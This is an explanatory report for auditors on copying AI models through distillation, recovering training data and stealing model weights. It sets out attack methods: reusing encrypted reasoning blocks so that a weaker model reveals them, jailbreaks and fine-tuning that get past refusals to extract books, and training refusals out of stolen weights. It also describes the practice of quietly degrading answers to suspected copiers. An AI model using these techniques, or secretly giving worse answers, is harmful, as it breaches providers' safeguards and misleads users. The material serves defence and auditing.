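Distillation is a standard training method. A developer has a strong model (the teacher) answer a set of prompts and trains a weaker one (the student) to give similar answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Someone who wants a better coding model might send the teacher 100,000 programming problems, run the code it returns, and train only on the code that works.

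The training step depends on how much the teacher's owner reveals. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p_T and p_S for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token. If the attacker can see the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, they adjust the student's weights to minimise

L_full = − Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) · log p_S(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

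where t runs over the positions in the answer and v over every token in the vocabulary. This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the attacker can see only the text, they minimise

L_text = − Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The second formula is the loss that developers use in ordinary training, with the teacher's answer in place of a web page.

Suppose the teacher gives "increase" a probability of 70%, "rise" 20% and "grow" 10% at some point in an answer. If the service returns the full probabilities, the student gets all three numbers from one example, rather than just the word the teacher picked. But if the service picks words according to those probabilities, the text loss averaged over many answers approaches the full loss. Hiding the probabilities therefore increases the number of queries needed to copy the model, but doesn't rule out copying.

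The copy may lack the original's safeguards. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives this as a main reason for concern about unauthorised distillation. The copy learns only from the answers in its training set, and an attacker who is collecting useful answers has good reason to delete the refusals.

### Recovering the parameters themselves

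A distilled student behaves like its teacher but has different weights. Researchers have also recovered some of a model's parameters through an API. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploited the last step of a language model's computation, which multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a matrix W to get one score for every token in the vocabulary.

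A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a list of d numbers by a matrix W, its last layer. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, while d is typically a few thousand at most, so the scores can vary in only d independent directions. An attacker who collects more than d lists of scores can count these directions to find d, then work out W up to an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's d, which OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

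OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack much harder, and it is now mostly a past threat. It never recovered more than one of a model's dozens of layers, so a thief would still need the weights file to run the original model. An auditor should nonetheless check what numerical detail an API returns, because an engineer could make the attack practical again by adding a convenient feature.

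### How the campaigns grew

In February 2026, Google complained of a campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

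Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that by June, Anthropic was accusing Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, 23 million to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

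The two Alibaba figures overlap in time and are consistent with each other. If no more than 28.8 million exchanges took place before 6 June, at least 122 million took place in the remaining 56 days. That is an average of about 2.2 million a day, below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Part of the increase could reflect Anthropic getting better at recognising Alibaba's accounts.

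Also in September, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

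OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models, beginning in the first week of July. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI didn't give a success rate. By 20 November, it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

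These totals measure activity, not all of which was copying. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models'. Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning up material Zhipu had already collected. Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the exchanges ended up in a training set, or how much they helped.

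### What a usage monitor could see

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. That is one every 100 seconds around the clock. The average per account over the full three months is less certain because Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts. The 151 million exchanges come to about 1.6 million a day. If between 3,500 accounts (the peak-day figure) and 5,000 (roughly the size of the first of Alibaba's two main pools) were active at any one time, each sent an average of about 330 to 470 a day.

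Several other campaigns put far less load on each account. The table divides the reported exchanges by the reported accounts and days. The June figures for Alibaba come from Lawfare, those for OpenAI's July case from Tom's Hardware, and the rest from Anthropic.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
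| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Extraction attempts on OpenAI | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 | about 2 |

If the accounts in each campaign shared the load evenly, an alarm set at 1,000 requests per account per day would have missed all six campaigns. A much lower threshold would flag honest customers. A developer running a coding agent can easily send several hundred requests in a working day, because the agent makes a new one after every tool call.

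A monitor does much better when it compares accounts with each other, because most of the following signals would mean little in a single account. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request. In the February campaigns, Anthropic saw DeepSeek accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could need.

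Comparing accounts works less well when the attacker hides among other people's traffic. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. SenseTime, a Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that resell access to Claude and log what their users do. Those prompts were real users' questions, so they contained nothing suspicious for a monitor to find.

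### Why hidden reasoning is valuable, and how it leaked

Several of these campaigns targeted reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces while working towards an answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be one number, but the trace can run to thousands of words and show how the model broke the problem down, which approaches it dropped and how it checked the result. Training a student model on the trace gives it an example of every step, so it doesn't have to discover a method from the answer alone.

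For this reason Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped showing customers the full trace and now offer a summary at most. But the model still needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, so the companies chose to encrypt it and send it as an unreadable block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. They could have stored it on their own servers instead.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that these blocks could be reused in another conversation, even a different user's, and usually with a different model from the same company. Each provider appeared to use a single encryption key for everything. The researchers took blocks produced by a strong, well-defended model and passed them to a cheaper one with weaker training against revealing its reasoning. The provider's system decrypted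 each block, and the researchers got the cheaper model to write out the contents.

The researchers couldn't confirm that the recovered text was exact because they had no original to compare it with. But providers report how many reasoning tokens they bill for, and on 120 programming problems the length of the recovered text closely matched those counts. Anthropic's Fable 5 was a partial exception, because in July no other Claude model accepted its blocks.

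The flaw also affected ordinary customers. Developers often publish logs of their sessions, and some of these contained encrypted blocks that the developers couldn't read and so couldn't check. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories, recovering 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys.

Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers ran their tests in early July and told the providers, after which the same attacks stopped working. By then others seem to have found the weakness as well. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of replaying saved blocks in new sessions, and one method in OpenAI's July case was similar. OpenAI correctly stresses that the operators did not break its encryption, but an auditor who checked only the strength of the encryption would have passed all three providers. The providers accepted the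 blocks too widely, which an auditor could have found by moving a block from one account to another.

Panfilov and colleagues also compared reasoning from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with reasoning from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reported the comparison as a sign that Moonshot and Zhipu may have trained on extracted traces. Similar wording is some evidence of this, but models can also sound alike because they trained on the same public transcripts. Moonshot denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation.

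### Copying without the traces

Someone could copy a model's reasoning even if its provider kept the reasoning traces perfectly secret. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (March 2026), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a model to make up plausible traces from what the provider does show, a method they call Trace Inversion.

They first collected questions, traces and answers from an open model, whose traces anyone can read. They had another model summarise the traces, and trained an "inversion" model to reconstruct each trace from the question, summary and answer. They then sent about 10,000 questions to the target, GPT-5.4 mini, and gave the inversion model those questions with the target's visible summaries and answers. Finally, they trained a student on the inversion model's invented traces followed by the target's real answers, using the text loss above.

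After this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 52.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but it scored 16.4% when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on the target's summaries and answers. In a second test, the inversion model had learned from a very weak open model with 1.5 billion parameters. A Qwen student trained on the inversion model's output scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% when trained on the weak model's own traces.

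The gap between 16.4% and 52.4% probably overstates what the student gained, because training on bare answers can damage a model that can already reason. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's score on MATH500 fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on answers alone. Some of the benefit of invented traces may therefore come from avoiding this damage. The students were also small, and nobody has published a similar test at the scale of a frontier model.

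Still, the invented traces don't need to match the target's real ones to be useful for training. In a test on a target with visible traces, the invented ones shared only about half their words with the originals and still improved the student models. A version of the method also works without summaries, so a company could block it completely only by withholding its model's answers. An audit report should therefore claim only that hiding the traces makes the attack harder.

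### OpenAI's before-and-after test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with new protections for its reasoning. Three days later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* compared it with GPT-6 Astra under its original protections. The average success rate of attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Six attacker models ran the attacks and adapted them to the system's responses, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

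OpenAI ran this test internally, choosing the attackers as well as building the defences. The test's use of adaptive attacks is a strength. But the average success rate is the wrong measure for this threat, because a real attacker drops methods that fail. Anthropic saw one lab send over 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique, then build a larger campaign on the few that worked. An auditor should ask for the best technique's success rate as well as the average.

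Even a low success rate would yield a lot of data at this scale. An attacker who made 3 million attempts a day, the number of exchanges on Alibaba's busiest day, would collect 1.6 million traces at a 54.0% success rate and 6,000 at 0.2%. Two days at the lower rate would yield more examples than Zhang and colleagues used. This assumes that the accounts stay open, which is doubtful if nearly every request is an obvious failed attack. The amount of data collected therefore depends on how quickly the company closes accounts as well as how often the model leaks traces.

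OpenAI also tested whether exact traces help a student learn cybersecurity. It trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's programming and defensive security work, one with the exact traces and one with the summaries a customer would see. After the first round of training, the student with exact traces generally did better. After a further round of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success), it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computing tested per problem. With less, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of offensive skills, which may be right, but the evidence is mixed. The experiment also doesn't show how much either student gained over a model with no teacher, which would be a better measure of the threat.

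### Disputed claims

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry argued that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

The ministry is right about the technique. AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI has sold distillation as a service. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* goes further and calls training on other companies' closed models a long-standing grey area. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, he first answered that AI companies generally distil. The American institute Ai2 trained its Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models, and Nvidia trained its Nemotron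 models largely on the outputs of Chinese models with public weights.

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described the companies' complaint as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. The allegations of stolen credit cards and API keys are more serious, because those would be crimes whatever the attacker did with the answers.

The companies making these accusations also stand to gain from them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, linked the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's share offering, which depends heavily on how easily rivals can copy its models. Anthropic has used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, and a company with expensive models has an obvious interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying. Its figures may still be accurate, but only Anthropic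 can see the logs behind them. CyberScoop, in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), similarly noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking its July case to Moonshot.

Part of the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI can't be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes models that came out later: Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). The last two came out after the period in which DeepSeek is supposed to have used them. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept revising during 2025, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model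 that OpenAI lets anyone download and use.

These errors don't disprove the rest of the advisory, and several American companies independently report similar campaigns. But because of the errors, an auditor shouldn't use the advisory as proof of which model was trained on another's outputs. There is good evidence that large, disguised campaigns exist, but much weaker evidence that Chinese developers owe most of their progress to them, because checking that claim would require access to the developers' training data.

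### What the defences cost honest users

The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the copies turn out worse. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes one way to do this. During generation, the method shifts the teacher's choice of words towards text that would harm a student trained on it, while trying to keep the final answer correct. One of the method's developers reported in a talk that, at settings where the teacher still got 80% of problems right, students trained on the altered traces scored about 45%, compared with 62% for students trained on ordinary text from an equally accurate teacher.

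The alterations were noticeable in some traces, which contained fragments of computer code in the middle of a word problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker thought a copier could probably get round the method by filtering, and the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies already have systems for spotting such countermeasures. An honest customer is less likely to check for them. Stronger alterations also make the teacher less accurate, and a customer who gets a worse answer has no way to know why.

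The number of honest customers this affects depends on the detector. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 3,500 of which belong to distillers, and a detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 3,150 distillers and nearly 10,000 honest customers, so about three-quarters of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to honest customers. If a distiller passes its own customers' questions to Claude, as Moonshot allegedly did, the altered answers would also reach people who don't know they are using Claude.

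Altered answers could also spoil an audit, because measuring a model's abilities involves sending thousands of similar prompts on a narrow subject, which is what a distillation detector looks for. An auditor should get written confirmation that the company has switched off alterations for the test accounts, then compare the results with those from an account the company doesn't know about.

In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that hiding a model's reasoning leaves customers paying for tokens they can't inspect. He argues that the reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so a customer who can't see it may notice too late to prevent damage.

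### What an auditor should examine

An auditor should start by listing every route to the model. Besides the company's own API and consumer subscriptions, these may include cloud platforms that host the model, services that forward requests to many models, and unofficial resellers. A safeguard on one route does not protect the others. In September, OpenAI was still working to give partner-hosted versions of its models the protections that its own products had. A company may have to ask its partners for logs before it can tell whether a campaign is spread across several platforms.

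The auditor can buy access from a few resellers, with the company's agreement, and check whether the company's monitoring detects it. Unofficial resale is fairly common. According to a summary of a committee's investigation by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, users had copied and modified just two of the open-source tools that reroute requests about 11,000 times. Some customers also have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data. Anthropic found people using a service with such an agreement to hide what they were asking, so the auditor should establish how much traffic the monitoring doesn't cover.

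The basic test for reasoning traces is to try an encrypted block in a different conversation, under a different account, and with every other model the company still serves. With six models, there are 36 combinations of source and reader, and testing them all is easy to automate. Old and cheap models matter most because Panfilov and colleagues used them to carry out their attack. The newest protections may depend on the type of customer. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stops new API accounts from editing the messages that precede the model's reasoning, so the auditor should check what older accounts can do.

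A practice campaign would test the monitoring more directly. The auditor could spread harmless but repetitive requests over several hundred accounts, at a few requests each per day, and record how many exchanges get through before anyone notices, how many of the accounts the company then links together, and how soon a banned tester can regain access. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. A different group, which Anthropic banned in May for concealing biology research, returned within days.

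## Recovering training data from a model

An attacker who can query a model may learn about its training data, which can include private messages, medical records and copyrighted books. Some attackers get the model to reproduce text from the training data. Others find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, or what proportion of the records had a certain property.

### Why models memorise

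Training raises the probability that a model gives to each passage it sees. A model can do much of this by learning grammar and widely known facts, but nobody can predict a stranger's phone number from general knowledge. The model can make that number more probable only by storing something close to it in the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which memorisation increased with model size and with the number of copies of the text in the training data.

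Some memorisation also makes a model more accurate. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that a model has to memorise some training labels to get close to the lowest possible error. Roughly, this is because many kinds of example occur only once in the training set, and the model can handle the next example of that kind only by remembering the first. A developer therefore can't expect to remove all memorisation without losing some accuracy.

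A model doesn't always reproduce the text it has memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights store the text, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. A failed extraction attempt therefore doesn't show that the model has stored nothing.

### What attackers need and what they get

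To extract training data, an attacker needs query access and often a few words of the original. Researchers usually test for this by taking 100 tokens of known training text, giving the model the first 50, and counting a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. Images are harder to recover from a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that produce a picture resembling a class of training images without reproducing any of them. Researchers have reconstructed actual training examples from some simple networks, but they needed the weights.

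In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The attacker needs some measure of how well the model predicts the record, and gets a yes or no that may be wrong. This can still do harm. If a hospital trained the model on the records of patients with a rare disease, a correct yes reveals a diagnosis. Attackers can also use membership inference to support extraction, by generating a lot of text and keeping whatever the test flags as training data.

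Property inference reveals a property of the whole training dataset, such as the share of customers from one ethnic group. The attacker typically trains models on datasets with different shares and checks which ones the target model most resembles. Some versions of the attack require the model's weights, while others require only the ability to query it. An attacker who can also poison the training data can make the inference more accurate.

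### The likelihood-ratio test

The simplest membership test says yes whenever the model predicts a record well. It fails on easy records, since any decent model can complete a common proverb. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by asking how well the model would have predicted the same record without training on it. Write x for the record and ℓ for the target model's loss on it, which is high when the model predicts badly. The test computes

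Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x was in the training set) / p(ℓ | x was not in the training set)

and says yes if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate the two probabilities, the attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with x and some without, and fits a bell curve to the losses in each group. For the proverb, the two curves nearly coincide, so Λ is close to 1 and the test makes no strong claim. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, says that no other test based on the same evidence finds more members at a given rate of false alarms.

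Researchers used to judge these attacks by average accuracy, which can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy. Average accuracy can also make an attack look better than it is. In an experiment on an image classifier, the simple test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the images it was most confident about were in the training data.

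Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a membership inference attack's true-positive rate (the share of training examples that it flags as members of the training data) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags), such as 0.1% or less.

Even an attack with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when few of the tested records are members of the training set. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 1% of the tested records are members. Out of 100,000 records, 1,000 are members, and the attack flags 10 of them. It also flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members. A flagged record therefore has a 10 in 109 chance of being a member, or about 9%. If half the records were members, that chance would be about 91%. An audit report that gives only the two error rates omits the share of members among the tested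 records, which readers need to work out how likely a flagged record is to be a member.

### Membership inference on language models

Training shadow models the size of a frontier model would cost far too much, so most researchers tried less compute-intensive attacks on language models, which often performed close to random guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked whether the likelihood-ratio test would do better. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each on web text and used 128 shadow models for most attacks.

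The main measure is the AUC, which is the same as the AUROC used for backdoor probes. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. When the models saw each document once and trained on the standard amount of text for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. The attack worked better when models trained on the same text more than once. Its AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model that trained once on a whole dataset, and 0.744 against one that trained twice on half of it.

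Carlini and colleagues argue that a low AUC could hide a few people whom the attack identifies with near certainty. That doesn't seem to have happened here. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 records with the highest scores for one model and found that 287 had not been in the training set, even though half of all the records tested had. If only 1% of the tested records had been in the training set, a record with a score this high would have about a 2.4% chance of being one of them.

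The researchers also tried to extract the 713 records that the membership inference attack had correctly flagged, and failed. Extracting even the easiest record would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes extraction as a stronger attack than membership inference, and in this experiment success at membership inference did not predict success at extraction.

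Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 on large models. Hayes and colleagues point out that the non-members in these studies were documents written after the model was trained, so the attack may only have learned to tell new text from old. An auditor should be suspicious of any result that relies on this comparison. However, larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of training data was held fixed, so the weak results on small models don't show that the attack would also be weak on frontier models.

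### Whole books from production models

Extraction has produced much stronger results, at least for famous books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage, and the model produced everything else. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and appeared in the right order. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

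| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed | Cost of main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

A model could not reproduce thousands of words of a novel by chance, so these results also prove that the recovered passages were in the training data. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried the attack on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and it failed at the first step.

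Most of their other runs recovered 10% of the book or less. They also chose most of the books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised them. Copies and quotations of such books are common online, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a medical record that appeared once in its training data. The results also can't be used to rank the four models, because each ran with different settings. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and starting from later chapters could bring out more text. Its 4.0% figure is therefore partly due to its safeguards, and the model may have memorised much more.

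### A disputed result from fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues tried to bypass such safeguards by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Cooper, who co-led the study of production models, accepts that the models reproduced long passages but rejects the percentages.

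The percentages count any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Researchers usually require about 37 words (50 tokens), because shorter matches can easily happen by chance. The summaries also gave the models names, events and sometimes phrases from the book, which a good writer could reassemble into matching sentences. Cooper wanted the same test run on books published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues did run a different control, which somewhat weakens their case because GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning only on synthetic stories.

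Liu and colleagues' breakdown by length largely supports the objection. In tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so the long runs made up roughly 3% of a typical book. There were exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where GPT-4o produced 68.9% of the book in runs of at least 50 words. They also compared the books with text generated for unrelated books and found far fewer matches. This helps to answer the objection about chance, but it doesn't address the summaries, which came from the right book.

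Their test of Llama-3.1-405B matters more for an audit. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model scored up to 92.0% and produced as many as 2,680 words in a row. That training cut the scores to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels raised them to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The flawed measure probably explains some of the recovery, but hardly all of it. A model's refusal to recite a text is therefore poor evidence that the text can't be recovered from it, especially if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

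### Differential privacy

A developer can limit memorisation during training instead of trying to block it afterwards. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

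A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. The definition limits the true-positive rate of any membership inference attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, to at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. In the earlier example, a positive result could raise the chance of membership from 1% to no more than 2.7%.

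The most widely used method, DP-SGD, caps how far each training example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update. The noise also hides useful patterns, so the model usually becomes less accurate. Developers often choose a large ε to avoid this. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census, which used ε = 19.61. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formula alone would allow an attack that finds every member with almost no false alarms. The real protection may be much better than this worst-case bound, but someone has to measure it.

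The guarantee also weakens when one person appears in several records. In the worst case, someone whose address is in 20 documents gets 20 times the ε. Differential privacy doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model's abilities, and in experiments it has failed to prevent property inference. This is expected, because a model that learns anything useful from a population will reflect its characteristics.

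### What an auditor can measure

The most direct test uses planted records, often called canaries. The auditor might invent 10,000 people with random identity numbers, add a randomly chosen half to the training data, and hold out the rest. After training, the auditor runs a membership inference attack on both halves. The random split avoids the flaw in the earlier studies of large models, where the two groups differed in date or style.

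If the attack flags 10% of the planted records and 0.1% of those kept back, the ratio is 100, which points to an ε of at least ln 100, or about 4.6. A developer who had claimed an ε of 2 would probably have made a mistake in the analysis or the code. But 0.1% is only five of the 5,000 records kept back, so the auditor should also give a margin of error. Vassilev and colleagues describe statistical methods that need only one training run, which makes this kind of test more practical for large models.

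An auditor who arrives after training can't plant anything in the original data, but can still measure extraction on a sample of it, using text from after the training cutoff as a control. The report should state the minimum length of a match, the number of attempts, and whether the safeguards were on. The auditor should also repeat the test on the model from before safety training and, if customers can fine-tune the model, after fine-tuning.

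For routine monitoring, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) suggests a check that requires less computation. It divides the model's loss on new data by its loss on the training data. This ratio closely tracked the success of the likelihood-ratio attack, but because it is an average, it could look fine while a few unusual people remain exposed.

A low extraction rate shows only that the prompts the auditor tried failed, and someone may find better ones. Records planted once in the training data don't measure the risk to a person whose details appear on 50 web pages, so the auditor should plant some records repeatedly.

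None of these tests covers property inference, which is easy to overlook. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compared their list of attacks with MITRE ATLAS, a widely used public catalogue, and found no entry for property inference. If the make-up of a company's customer base is worth stealing, the auditor needs a separate test, such as training small models on different mixes of customers and trying to tell the models apart using only queries.

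## Stealing or altering model weights by intrusion

An attacker who copies a model's weights gets everything the model contains, while distilling the model or extracting its training data gives only part of it. The company also cannot end the attacker's access to the copy by closing an account.

### What a thief gains

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights, hardware and a description of the model's architecture, though they may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

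A thief who steals a model's weights escapes most of its safeguards, because the request filters, usage limits, logs and power to ban customers all depend on the company's own servers. Training puts refusals into the weights, but the thief can probably train them out. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. Its public model, Fable 5, has the same weights but comes with filters that block more requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, however well Fable 5 had done in jailbreak tests.

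The owner can't undo a theft. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites March 2023 press reports about a language model from Meta and January 2024 press reports about one from the French company Mistral.

### How attackers could reach the weights

RAND sorts its 38 attack routes into nine categories. For each route, it looked for a real attack that had used it and, where it found none, relied on its experts' judgement. Model extraction and distillation are on the list, but most of the routes are older than AI.

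Four of the categories cover ordinary network intrusion. The attacker runs their own code on a company machine, takes over an employee's credentials, breaks the system that controls access, or bypasses it. The intruders who breached LastPass, a password manager, first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. An attacker may only need to find a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights to bypass the access controls.

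An attacker who wants inside access might bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Companies can avoid part of this dispute by letting staff use the weights through software that returns results but makes the weight file hard to copy.

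Anthropic also requires a second person to approve access. The employee requesting it must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires. That should stop a lone disgruntled engineer, but it would do less against two people working together or a senior executive. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

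Physical attacks range from armed break-ins to using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Attackers can also avoid breaking in by compromising a software package that the company's own programmers install.

Some copies of the weights are stored in data centres that the developer doesn't control, such as those of a cloud provider or customer. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent protections, including access logs, penetration testing and defences against insiders. An auditor can confirm that this requirement exists by examining Anthropic, but has to examine the partners to find out whether they comply.

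RAND stresses that a company can't make up for weakness in one category by spending more on another. For example, even excellent network security doesn't stop a bribed engineer from walking out with a copy of the weights on a disk.

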